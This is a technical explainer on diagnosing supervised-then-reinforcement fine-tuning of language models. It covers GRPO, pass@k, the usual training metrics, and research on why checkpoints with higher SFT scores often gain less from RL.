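# Diagnosing supervised-then-reinforcement fine-tuning of language models

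## How the two stages work and what is measured in each

After learning to predict text from a very large corpus (pretraining), most language models that chat or reason go through two stages of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to reproduce good answers to a fixed set of prompts. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

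The two stages have different metrics and are often run by different teams. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) describes industrial teams that each handle one stage and optimise their own metrics. Both sets of metrics can look good even when the final model is worse than it should be, or worse than a checkpoint the developers had already saved. To tell which has happened, developers need to understand what each stage does to a model and what its metrics measure.

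### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the tokens so far. Multiplying those probabilities along an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. RL researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, a policy, and write it π. For a prompt x and an example answer with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the SFT loss is

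L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

averaged over the examples; Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, give this as the standard objective. A token to which the model gave probability 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of each example token in its place.

During SFT, the model always continues from the example's own text. When it answers a real prompt, it continues from what it has just written, so one mistake can lead it into text unlike anything in the examples. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that behaviour cloning, an older, related method from RL research, has the same weakness.

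The loss also measures agreement with one particular text rather than correctness, so it can penalize a correct solution in other words as much as a wrong one. Jiang and colleagues formalize this by rewriting the SFT update as an RL update with an implied reward. That reward is 1/π(y | x) when a sampled answer matches the example exactly, and zero for every other answer, right or wrong. The less probable the example is under the model, the larger the reward for matching it.

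### Reinforcement learning and GRPO

RL drops the example answers. The model samples an answer y to a prompt x, a reward function r scores it, and training adjusts the policy to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where the average E runs over prompts and over answers sampled from π itself. In maths and code the reward is usually verifiable, meaning that a program computes it by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running unit tests. The second term is a brake. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy π₀, usually the SFT checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one point in training), and β sets how heavily that distance counts.

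*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes both stages with one formula, in which the update is a sum over tokens and each term is a coefficient times the direction that makes that token more likely. In SFT, the tokens come from the dataset and the coefficient is always 1. In RL, the tokens come from the model's own answers and the coefficient depends on the reward, so it can be negative. RL can therefore make a wrong answer less likely directly, while SFT can do so only by making the example answers more likely.

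Which model generates the training answers also affects the results. Shao and colleagues further fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on sampled answers that a check had marked correct. In one version, the SFT model generated all the answers beforehand; in the other, the model being trained generated new ones as training went on. The two versions did about equally well early on, but the one with new answers did clearly better later. This makes sense because the model being trained starts out nearly identical to the SFT model and then drifts away from it.

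To turn a reward into a coefficient, RL needs a baseline: is 0.6 a good score on this prompt or a poor one? The older method PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without the second network. It samples a group of G answers, or rollouts, to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Rollout i gets the advantage

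Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the group's G rewards. Every token in the rollout gets that same advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as entirely a matter of an answer's value relative to its peers on that prompt.

If three of eight rollouts are correct (reward 1) and five are wrong (reward 0), the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each correct rollout then has advantage (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. (Code that divides by G − 1 rather than G in the standard deviation gets +1.21 and −0.72.) The update raises the probability of the tokens in the three correct answers and lowers it for the tokens in the other five. Every token in an answer has the same advantage, so the update gives a muddled step in a correct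 solution the same weight as the good steps around it.

If all eight answers are correct, every reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward part of the update. The same holds if all eight are wrong. In both cases, the model learns nothing about the task from generating and grading the eight answers, although a KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy towards the reference.

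Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out exactly how the size of the update depends on the split. With right-or-wrong rewards and k of G rollouts correct, and leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the update on one prompt is

√(k(G − k))/G × (average direction of the correct rollouts − average direction of the wrong ones)

The first factor is the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, it is 0.50 when four are correct, 0.48 when three are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are correct, and zero when none or all are correct.

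If the model solves a problem with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, this probability is under 1% if the model solves the problem half the time and 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Larger groups are unanimous less often, and with the 64 rollouts per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, the 66% falls to about 4%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with measured solve rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. The figure would differ for a stronger or weaker model.

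The share also changes during training. In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw the proportion of all-correct prompts keep rising as their model improved, so fewer prompts in each batch contributed to training. They began to discard groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full of mixed groups. This was the last of several changes, and it raised their model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points.

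### Why SFT comes first

Unanimous groups are much of the reason SFT usually comes before RL. A model that never solves a problem, or never puts its answer where the checker can find it, produces only all-wrong groups, and RL has nothing to strengthen. SFT can get the model to succeed on such problems some of the time. It can also go too far, since RL learns nothing from problems that the SFT checkpoint always solves. The survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues describes a trade-off in which very close imitation concentrates the model's probabilities so much that RL has little left to explore.

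Running SFT before RL is older than reasoning models, since RL from human feedback already began with an SFT stage, but DeepSeek's R1 model did a lot to make it standard. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) first trained R1-Zero by RL alone, which raised its AIME 2024 accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9% but left its reasoning hard to read and prone to mixing English and Chinese. For R1 itself, the company added a small SFT stage with thousands of conversational examples before RL, then ran another round of SFT and RL.

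Researchers have since tried to merge the stages, for instance by including example answers in the RL updates. Kang and colleagues judged in 2025 that none of these methods had replaced SFT followed by RL, and *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the two-stage sequence still performs better.

### pass@1 and pass@k

The usual score for a checkpoint is pass@1, the chance that one sampled answer to a problem is correct, averaged over the problems in a benchmark. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. To estimate it for one problem, sample n answers (at least k), count the c correct ones, and compute

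pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer.

Three of the eight rollouts above are correct, so pass@1 is 3/8 = 0.375. For pass@2, both answers are wrong in 10 of the 28 pairs, so the estimate is 1 − 10/28 = 0.64. For pass@4, it is 1 − 5/70 = 0.93. From k = 6 upwards, it is exactly 1 because only five answers are wrong.

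*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) showed that the formula with C is unbiased, while plugging the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives estimates that are too low on average, however many problems are included. Here, the simpler formula gives 0.61 for pass@2 and 0.85 for pass@4. Even the unbiased estimate can be imprecise with only eight samples per problem. Kang and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem to estimate pass@64.

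Two models with the same pass@1 can behave very differently. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@8 is 0.996. If RL then trains on similar problems with groups of eight attempts per problem, every group from the first model will be all correct or all incorrect, but almost none from the second will be. This is roughly why Kang and colleagues use pass@k at large k to predict RL results.

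### The usual readings

Training libraries log most of the other metrics automatically. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* defines the SFT metrics for TRL, a widely used open-source library, and its *GRPO Trainer* page defines the RL metrics.

| Stage | Reading | What the number is |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Training loss | Average of −log π per token since the last log entry, leaving out masked tokens such as padding |
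| SFT | Validation loss | The same average on examples held out of training |
| SFT | Benchmark pass@1 | Share of sampled answers that are correct on a separate test |
| RL | Reward | Average score of the current rollouts, adding up the reward functions by weight |
| RL | KL divergence | Average distance between the policy and the reference policy, over the rollouts |
| RL | Entropy | Average spread of the next-token probabilities, over the rollouts |
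| RL | Answer length | Average number of tokens the model generates per rollout |
| RL | Zero-spread share | Fraction of rollouts whose group all got the same reward |
| Both | Gradient norm | Length (L2 norm) of the update direction, before the trainer caps it |

Benchmark pass@1 is the only metric that comes from a separate test. The other metrics come from the training examples, held-out examples of the same kind, or the model's rollouts on the training prompts.

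Reward is the metric people watch most, and a rising curve shows that the model is scoring better on its training prompts under the scoring rule used. In the *DAPO* experiments, the final training reward often had little correlation with accuracy on held-out problems. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed runs, mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

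KL divergence can be missing from the logs or easy to misread. Hugging Face's trainer logs it only when β is above zero, and the default is zero, so a run on default settings has no KL curve. The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek-AI replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps when training R1-Zero, and after a reset, a small KL means only that the model is close to a recent version of itself. The trainer also computes KL on rollouts from the training prompts, so it is weak evidence of how the model now behaves on other prompts.

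Entropy is highest when many next tokens are about equally likely. Two tokens at 50% each give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. GRPO's clipping rule, which limits how much one round of updates can gain by changing a token's probability, can drive entropy down. *DAPO* gives an example with the usual 20% limit. A token at probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before the objective stops rewarding the increase, while a token at 0.9 can go almost to certainty, so rare tokens stay rare. Neither a rise nor a fall in entropy is good in itself, because rollouts become near copies of one another when entropy is too low, and the model drifts into gibberish and repetition when it is too high.

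Length is similarly ambiguous. Longer answers can contain more checking and backtracking, or just more repetition, and the average also depends on how many rollouts hit the length limit, which the trainer logs separately. A shrinking gradient norm can mean that the policy has settled or that the rewards within most groups have become identical; the zero-spread share helps tell these apart. Training–inference mismatch, the small gap between the probabilities that the sampling and training software give the same tokens, can affect all of the RL readings.

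### Four meanings of "worse"

When someone reports that a model came out of the pipeline worse, they may be making any of four comparisons:

- with the model that the same RL run would have produced from a different starting checkpoint;
- with the SFT checkpoint, on the tasks that RL was supposed to improve;
- with the base model, on other tasks;
- with the same policy at an earlier point in the RL run.

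Comparing the final policy with the SFT checkpoint takes one extra evaluation. Detecting a decline during the RL run requires saving checkpoints along the way and testing them on held-out problems. Finding out which stage damaged performance on other tasks requires testing those tasks before SFT, between the two stages, and after RL.

The comparison with another starting checkpoint takes the most compute because it requires a second RL run. Suppose checkpoint A scores 45 after SFT and 52 after RL, while checkpoint B scores 41 after SFT and 58 after RL. A team that trained only A would see a seven-point gain and no fault on any chart. It wouldn't learn that B would have finished six points higher unless it also ran RL on B, and in the experiments by Kang and colleagues a single RL run took up to five days. The RL model in *DeepSeekMath* beat its SFT checkpoint on every benchmark reported,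 including some with no related questions in the RL training set, but this doesn't show whether another SFT checkpoint would have led to a better model.

Much of the published evidence on SFT-then-RL concerns this lost gain. The models often improved during RL, but by less than they could have, so the evidence does not necessarily show that RL made a model worse in absolute terms. Kang and colleagues evaluated several checkpoints from each RL run on seven mathematics benchmarks and reported the best result. That is a fair way to compare starting points, but it would not reveal whether a model declined after its peak or forgot something outside mathematics.

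## Higher scores after SFT, smaller gains from RL

Kang and colleagues ran RL on many SFT checkpoints, using more than a million GPU hours, and found that the checkpoint with the highest benchmark score after SFT often did not score highest after RL. A team with a dozen SFT checkpoints and only enough compute to run RL on one will usually pick the one with the highest score after SFT.

The experiments used three models. Llama3-8B-Instruct went through SFT on maths solutions from the Llama-Nemotron dataset, written by the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and then RL on the training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems. Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-base went through SFT on the AceReasoner1.1-SFT dataset and then RL on DeepScaleR, another set of maths problems. Every RL run used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty, and made three passes over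 the problems. The score is pass@1 averaged over seven maths benchmarks, from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to olympiad questions.

Kang and colleagues used the same source of examples for some of the SFT runs but varied the number of examples and epochs (passes through the examples). They trained the other runs for one epoch each and varied which examples they used: the shortest in the dataset, the longest, a random sample or a mixture.

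### Repeated examples, short examples and Qwen3

Repeating the same examples kept raising SFT scores after it had stopped helping the final model. Mistral's score after SFT rose for up to four epochs, but its score after RL levelled off after two. Eight epochs took four times the compute of two and gave a better SFT score, but the model was visibly worse after RL. In one Llama comparison on the MATH-500 benchmark, a model trained on more varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower after SFT than one trained on repeated examples, but about 6 points higher after RL.

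For the same SFT compute, training for two epochs on half the examples usually works better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after RL. But continuing to add epochs because the SFT score is still rising can lead to smaller gains from RL.

Training on short examples also produced misleading SFT scores. Solutions in these datasets range from about 700 to 8,000 tokens. Llama and Mistral's SFT scores rose faster when the models were trained on the shortest examples than on random ones, but their scores after RL were significantly lower. Kang and colleagues argue that short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so it picks them up quickly without learning much that would help it on harder problems. This matters in practice because several popular methods for selecting SFT data favour examples that are natural or easy for the model.

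With Mistral, SFT on short examples could even be worse than no SFT. Small amounts of this data lowered the scores after both SFT and RL. Larger amounts brought both scores back up, but the score after RL took more data to recover. So at some dataset sizes, SFT seemed to have done no harm, but running RL directly on the original model would have produced a better model.

Qwen3 is the hardest case for anyone relying on SFT scores, because every SFT recipe raised its score substantially while the results after RL went in different directions:

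- More epochs on the same examples lowered the final score.
- More examples left it about where it was.
- The longest examples raised it, and a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest gave the best Qwen3 model in the study.

Several of the other recipes left Qwen3 well below the score it reached with RL on the base model alone. So SFT doesn't always hurt Qwen3, but its SFT score barely helped predict which recipes would hurt it.

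### Predicting the result after RL

The SFT score still partly predicts the score after RL. In one set of Llama runs, a straight-line fit on pass@1 after SFT explained 43% of the variation in pass@1 after RL. Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors that a team could measure before running RL, and settled on validation loss and pass@64.

They tested each measure by comparing the checkpoint ranking it predicted with the actual ranking after RL. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 when two rankings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated.

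| What differed between SFT runs | Model | pass@1 | Validation loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs and number of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Epochs and number of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The table has dashes because losses on different datasets aren't comparable. It leaves out Qwen3 because Kang and colleagues presented its results only as qualitative examples.

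Higher validation loss goes with smaller gains from RL. One sentence in the paper's introduction could be read to mean the opposite, but the experiments support this relationship. The practical advice is also consistent with it: discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher validation loss than the other checkpoints, then rank the rest by pass@64.

Validation loss can rise while the benchmark score rises. Suppose that at some point in a solution there are two good ways to continue, and the held-out solutions take one of them two-thirds of the time and the other one-third. A model that gives them probabilities of 60% and 30% has an average loss of 0.74 at that point. After several more epochs, the probabilities are 90% and 5%, and the average loss is 1.07. Pass@1 may well have gone up, because the model now sticks to an approach that usually works. But it rarely tries the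 alternative, so RL has fewer chances to reward that alternative.

The correlations come from small samples, 16 checkpoints for Llama and ten for Mistral. Kang and colleagues also fitted a line on half the checkpoints and used it to predict the final scores of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. For Llama, the average R² was 0.57 for pass@1, 0.88 for validation loss and 0.87 for pass@64. For Mistral, the averages were 0.29, 0.79 and 0.57, and each R² varied by about 0.3 or more between splits. Pass@64 predicted final scores clearly better than pass@1 for Llama, but for Mistral the difference was within the variation between splits.

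The 0.98 in the bottom row should also be read with caution, because it is an average over three levels of SFT compute, with only about four of the experiment's 12 Mistral checkpoints at each level. With four checkpoints, swapping two neighbours in a perfect ranking lowers the correlation to 0.8. Still, pass@64 beat pass@1 in all four comparisons, by 0.14 to 0.28.

### Why the model with the lower score can gain more

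Suppose model B from the pass@k example were weaker and solved each problem on only 40% of attempts. Model A still always solves half the problems and never solves the others. A has the higher pass@1, at 50% against 40%. But A's pass@64 is also 50%, while B's is 1 − 0.6⁶⁴, or almost exactly 100%.

If we now run GRPO on both with 16 rollouts per problem, all of A's groups are unanimous, so A learns nothing from the reward. Only about 0.03% of B's groups are unanimous. A typical group from B has six or seven correct answers, close to the ideal even split. RL can therefore raise B's success rate on every problem, while A stays at 50%.

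Real models fall between these extremes, and a large k is useful because of the harder problems. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 rollouts has a 15% chance of containing a correct answer. Kang and colleagues went through the RL problems three times, so each problem got 48 attempts, which raises that chance to 38% even if the model doesn't improve during training. Pass@64 uses a similar number of attempts, so it is roughly the share of problems on which RL will have at least one correct answer to learn from, provided that the benchmark problems resemble the training problems.

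RL could still raise a model's score above its initial pass@64, because training on problems it sometimes solves may help it with problems it never solves. Model A can't improve this way because it has no problems that it solves only sometimes.

### Coverage and cross-entropy

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, developed a theory of what a model needs from earlier training for later stages to work. They wrote mainly about pretraining, but the mathematics also applies to SFT, with some caveats. The central quantity is the coverage profile:

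Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here π is the model, π_D is the distribution the training answers came from, and the probability is over prompts x and answers y drawn from the data. Cov_N is the share of the data's answers whose probability under the model is at most 1/N of their probability under π_D. Smaller values are better.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the best one. How well it works depends on coverage, meaning whether the data contains enough correct answers. Chen and colleagues proved that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to work well. The theory for GRPO is less complete, and they say only that some form of coverage is probably necessary.

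The SFT loss is an estimate of cross-entropy, which, up to a constant, is the average of the logarithm of that same ratio π_D/π. Coverage instead depends on how often the ratio is very large. An average can look good while hiding a bad tail. For example, take a set of problems with exactly one acceptable solution each:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the solution | 1/4 on every problem | nearly 1 on 90% of problems, 1/1000 on the rest |
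| Average loss per answer | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| pass@1 | 25% | 90% |
| Cov₁₆ | 0 | 10% |
| pass@16 | 99% | 90% |

Model D has half the loss and a much higher pass@1, but on a tenth of the problems it almost never finds the solution, even in 16 attempts.

Chen and colleagues saw this when they trained small models to find paths through graphs. The models' KL divergence from the data kept falling during training, but their coverage sometimes got worse. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N better than KL did. Selecting checkpoints through a tournament designed around coverage also gave better pass@N than selecting the one with the lowest KL.

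A high loss can be harmless too. Suppose 1% of answers in the data distribution are of a type missing from the training sample, and the model gives that type zero probability. Its expected loss is then infinite, but its coverage is only 1% worse. The paper's main theorem generalizes this by showing that next-token training can reach good coverage with less data than it needs for a low cross-entropy.

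Validation loss is therefore a less reliable guide to RL results than its correlations suggest. It predicted them well when Kang and colleagues varied the amount of training on one dataset, probably because overfitting both raised the loss and narrowed the range of answers. When the loss rises for another reason, it may not predict them.

### TailSFT

If coverage is what RL needs, then SFT could aim for it directly. Standard SFT keeps raising the probability of examples that the model already fits well, and that probability has to come from other answers, some of them correct. Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026), in *TailSFT*, changed this by leaving out examples as the model learns them:

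1. Before training, record the starting model's loss on every example, averaged over its tokens.
2. At each training step, compute the current loss on each example in the batch and subtract the recorded one.
3. Drop a set fraction of the batch, choosing the examples whose loss has fallen furthest, and update the model on the rest.

The fraction stayed at a quarter throughout training on two of the code datasets. On the third code dataset and in maths, it rose steadily from zero to a half. The only extra preparation is one pass to record the starting losses.

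A simpler rule would drop any example whose loss is below a fixed level. Malladi and colleagues instead measure progress from the starting model, because it already has useful information about which correct answers are more likely than others. A fixed level would push all of those answers towards the same probability. In a simplified setting without prompts, they proved that their rule, with the best possible threshold, gives coverage at least as good as standard SFT or any fixed level. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that threshold, since coverage depends on the unknown distribution behind the data.

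They tested the method on OLMo-3 7B, an open base model, with one maths dataset and three code datasets. TailSFT gave a higher pass@16 than standard SFT in 15 of 18 combinations of dataset and benchmark, while pass@1 went up in some and down in others. On CruxEval-I, a test of working out a program's input from its output, standard SFT on the BigCode dataset raised pass@1 from the base model's 25.7% to 29.8% but lowered pass@16 from 70.5% to 61.7%, a drop that a team tracking only pass@1 would have missed. TailSFT reached 30.4% on pass@1 and 65.8% on pass@16, so it prevented a little under half of the loss in pass@16.

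Malladi and colleagues then ran GRPO from both kinds of checkpoint. These are the results on MBPP+, a Python programming benchmark, in order of pass@16 after SFT:

| SFT dataset | Method | pass@1 after SFT | pass@16 after SFT | pass@1 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCode | Standard | 53.0 | 74.7 | 69.6 |
| Magicoder | Standard | 55.4 | 75.3 | 70.5 |
| Magicoder | TailSFT | 54.6 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
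| BigCode | TailSFT | 51.4 | 78.8 | 73.5 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | Standard | 58.3 | 81.2 | 74.7 |
| OpenCodeInstruct | TailSFT | 55.8 | 82.4 | 76.3 |

On each dataset, the TailSFT checkpoint had a lower pass@1 than the standard SFT checkpoint before GRPO, but scored 1.6 to 3.9 points higher after it. Ranking the six checkpoints by pass@16 before GRPO gives exactly their order after GRPO, whereas the rank correlation for pass@1 is only 0.54. There are only six checkpoints, and the middle two are practically tied, but the result agrees with Kang and colleagues and comes from outside mathematics. The choice of dataset mattered at least as much as the method, since standard SFT on OpenCodeInstruct led to a better final model than TailSFT on either of the other datasets. In maths, TailSFT's advantage after GRPO was 2.6 points on the hardest MATH-500 problems and 1.2 on AIME.

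Part of the gain on BigCode may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. On BigCode and Magicoder, the TailSFT checkpoints used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and the standard ones 3 × 10⁻⁵. When both use 2 × 10⁻⁵, TailSFT's advantage in pass@16 shrinks from 4.1 points to 2.1 on BigCode but stays at about 3.5 on Magicoder. At 1 × 10⁻⁵, standard SFT reached 79.5% on BigCode and 80.7% on Magicoder, both higher than the TailSFT checkpoints in the table. The GRPO comparisons don't start from these runs, so they don't show whether filtering is better than simply lowering the learning rate. In the OpenCodeInstruct and maths comparisons, both methods used the same learning rate, and TailSFT still finished 1.2 to 2.6 points ahead.

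Malladi and colleagues also offer a check on whether TailSFT is likely to be worthwhile. They take the problems that the base model sometimes solves, with a pass@16 between 5% and 95%, and estimate each problem's pass@16 before and after a standard SFT run. They then divide the total decrease by the total increase. A ratio above 1 means that SFT lost more coverage than it gained. In the 11 cases where the ratio was above 1, TailSFT improved pass@16 on these problems ten times and made no real difference once. On HumanEval+, another programming benchmark, the ratio after SFT on OpenCodeInstruct was 0.23, and TailSFT lowered pass@16 by 2.7 points.

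### Where the predictors are weaker

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that base checkpoints with higher pass@k generally did better after RL. But the checkpoints came from different points in pretraining, and later checkpoints tend to be better by any measure, so this doesn't show that pass@k with a large k predicts performance after RL better than pass@1 does. On GSM8K, RL after SFT raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32, which reflects coverage, while RL straight from the base model raised both scores. This suggests that SFT is at least partly responsible for the narrowing of coverage that researchers often attribute to RL.

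Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found almost no correlation between accuracy after SFT and accuracy after GRPO at any k from 1 to 32. They put OLMo-2-1B through SFT on 361 versions of the GSM8K training solutions, nearly all with deliberate errors in some or all of the solutions, and then ran GRPO on each resulting model. Even the worst model finished only 1.8 points below the one trained on clean data, although some had been more than 40 points behind after SFT. When RL brings nearly every model to a similar accuracy, no measure taken before RL will rank the final models well.

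SFT did make a difference in another of their experiments. After GRPO, the model scored 69.3% pass@2 when SFT used only eight three-line examples, all with wrong sums, compared with 60.7% when it used the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% without SFT. Eight examples can do little more than teach the model an answer format, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Kang and colleagues' finding about short examples, although it appears to.

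*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that model rankings by pass@k at large k do not always hold after RL.

Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics, using GRPO on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Their final score for each SFT recipe is the best from any checkpoint across at least four RL runs, so a team that runs RL once should expect a lower score. Taking the maximum also favours recipes whose results vary more, so the best recipe on this measure may not be the best on average.

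Measuring pass@64 also takes a lot of compute. At 256 answers per problem, MATH-500 requires 128,000 answers per checkpoint. With the 8,000-token limit in these experiments, that is up to about a billion tokens, and the full evaluation had six more benchmarks. Kang and colleagues have open-sourced their evaluation tool, and they suggest estimating pass@k at large k from smaller samples, which would make the check practical for models with long answers.

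## SFT methods whose ranking reverses after RL

Kang and colleagues varied the examples and the amount of training, but not the SFT loss. Many researchers have proposed replacements for that loss, usually because the replacements give better scores straight after SFT. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Zhang, Yufeng Xu and colleagues tested whether those improvements last through RL. The improvements often shrank or disappeared, and sometimes the method that was ahead after SFT was behind after RL.

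### Different losses followed by the same RL

The main experiment used logic puzzles from SynLogic, a collection of programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. A larger model, Qwen3-8B, produced about 100,000 correct solutions. Zhang and colleagues used these to train 19 models from Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base with different SFT losses, then ran the same GRPO training on each.

The losses differ mainly in how they treat tokens that the model finds unlikely. If p is the probability the model gives to the example's next token, the standard loss is −log p. The alternatives included:

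- TopLogP, which uses −log p but skips tokens whose p is below a threshold, and BottomLogP, which skips those above it;
- TopP and BottomP, which apply the same two filters to the loss 1 − p, under which a token at p = 0.01 pulls on the model only a hundredth as hard as under −log p;
- a family of losses, (1 − p^α)/α, that runs from −log p to 1 − p as α goes from 0 to 1;
- TALR, which multiplies −log p by a power of p, so unlikely tokens count for less;
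- −log p plus a KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The table gives pass@1 on held-out puzzles, in percent. PEAR is the method that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| SFT loss | 1.7B after SFT | 1.7B after RL | 4B after SFT | 4B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.5 | 30.0 | 10.0 | 42.5 |
| TopLogP | 20.0 | 10.0 | 33.8 | 58.8 |
| TopP | 13.8 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| BottomLogP | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 26.3 |
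| BottomP | 3.8 | 16.3 | 32.5 | 38.8 |
| (1 − p^α)/α | 8.8 | 21.3 | 32.5 | 33.8 |
| TALR | 8.8 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 36.4 |
| KL penalty, β = 0.03 | 10.0 | 42.8 | – | – |
| PEAR | 20.0 | 45.0 | 32.5 | 63.8 |

On the 1.7B model, TopLogP lost half its score during RL, while standard SFT's score rose. Zhang and colleagues single out TopLogP as having the best scores after SFT and the worst result after RL, but the detailed numbers differ a little. TopLogP scored slightly below standard SFT before RL, and training with a strong KL penalty (β = 1) gave an even lower score after RL, 8.8%.

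Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which implies that the test had about 80 puzzles. The 2.5-point difference before RL is therefore two puzzles, while the 20-point difference after RL is 16 puzzles, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

On the 4B model, TopLogP finished ahead of everything except PEAR, so it isn't a bad loss in general. On the same model, TopP led standard SFT by 27.5 points before RL but only tied with it afterwards. Excluding PEAR, the rank correlation between pass@1 before and after RL is about 0.2 for the ten settings tried on the 1.7B model and 0.5 for the seven on the 4B model.

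*PriFT* (Wang, Salzmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in mathematics. It compares standard SFT with DFT, a loss that multiplies each token's −log p by the model's current p. Before RL, DFT on Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.4% over five maths benchmarks, while standard SFT averaged 23.2%, below the base model's 29.9%. After the same RL, standard SFT reached 42.7% and DFT 39.6%.

They attribute this to a feedback loop in DFT's weights. A token that already has a high probability gets a large weight, so training makes it more probable and raises its weight again. Unlikely tokens get less and less training. In many places, the model ends up giving nearly all the probability to one next token, so RL has few alternatives to reward.

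Wang and colleagues fixed this by taking the token weights from a frozen copy of the pre-SFT model. Their best version, PriFT-mass, trains only on tokens that the frozen copy ranks fairly high among the alternatives. Of the four methods they took through RL, it had the highest average accuracy both before RL (39.2%) and after (47.7%). So a loss that improves the SFT score doesn't have to lower accuracy after RL.

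### Does pass@k still work when the loss changes?

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether pass@k or majority voting (taking the most common of many answers) before RL predicted the methods' ranking after RL, and found that neither always did. On the 1.7B model, TopLogP, TopP and BottomP all had a pass@128 of 56.3% before RL, but their pass@1 afterwards ranged from 10.0% to 18.8%. Standard SFT had a pass@128 of only 20.0% before RL but beat all three afterwards.

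That last figure is inconsistent with the same standard SFT model's pass@8 of 27.5%. A model can't solve fewer puzzles in 128 attempts than in eight, so the two measurements must have been made differently. PEAR's results are also inconsistent, because its pass@64 with the usual settings on this model is 52.5% in one table, but no PEAR run has a pass@128 above 32.5% in another. Without standard SFT and PEAR, pass@128 ranks the other six losses fairly well, with a correlation of 0.74.

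The majority-vote scores also look doubtful. Standard SFT scored 0% on majority voting despite a pass@1 of 22.5%. Its pass@8 was hardly higher than its pass@1, so it must have solved mostly the same puzzles each time, and its most common answer should have been right on many of them.

The pass@8 scores contain no such contradiction, and they are nearly uncorrelated with pass@1 after RL across the ten settings. But eight attempts are too few to detect most of the puzzles a model solves only occasionally.

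On Qwen3-8B-Base before RL, DFT led standard SFT by 13 points in average accuracy and by 2.4 points in pass@16 (57.4% to 55.0%). Standard SFT did better after RL, so both metrics gave the wrong ranking, but pass@16 was less misleading because it showed a smaller lead for DFT.

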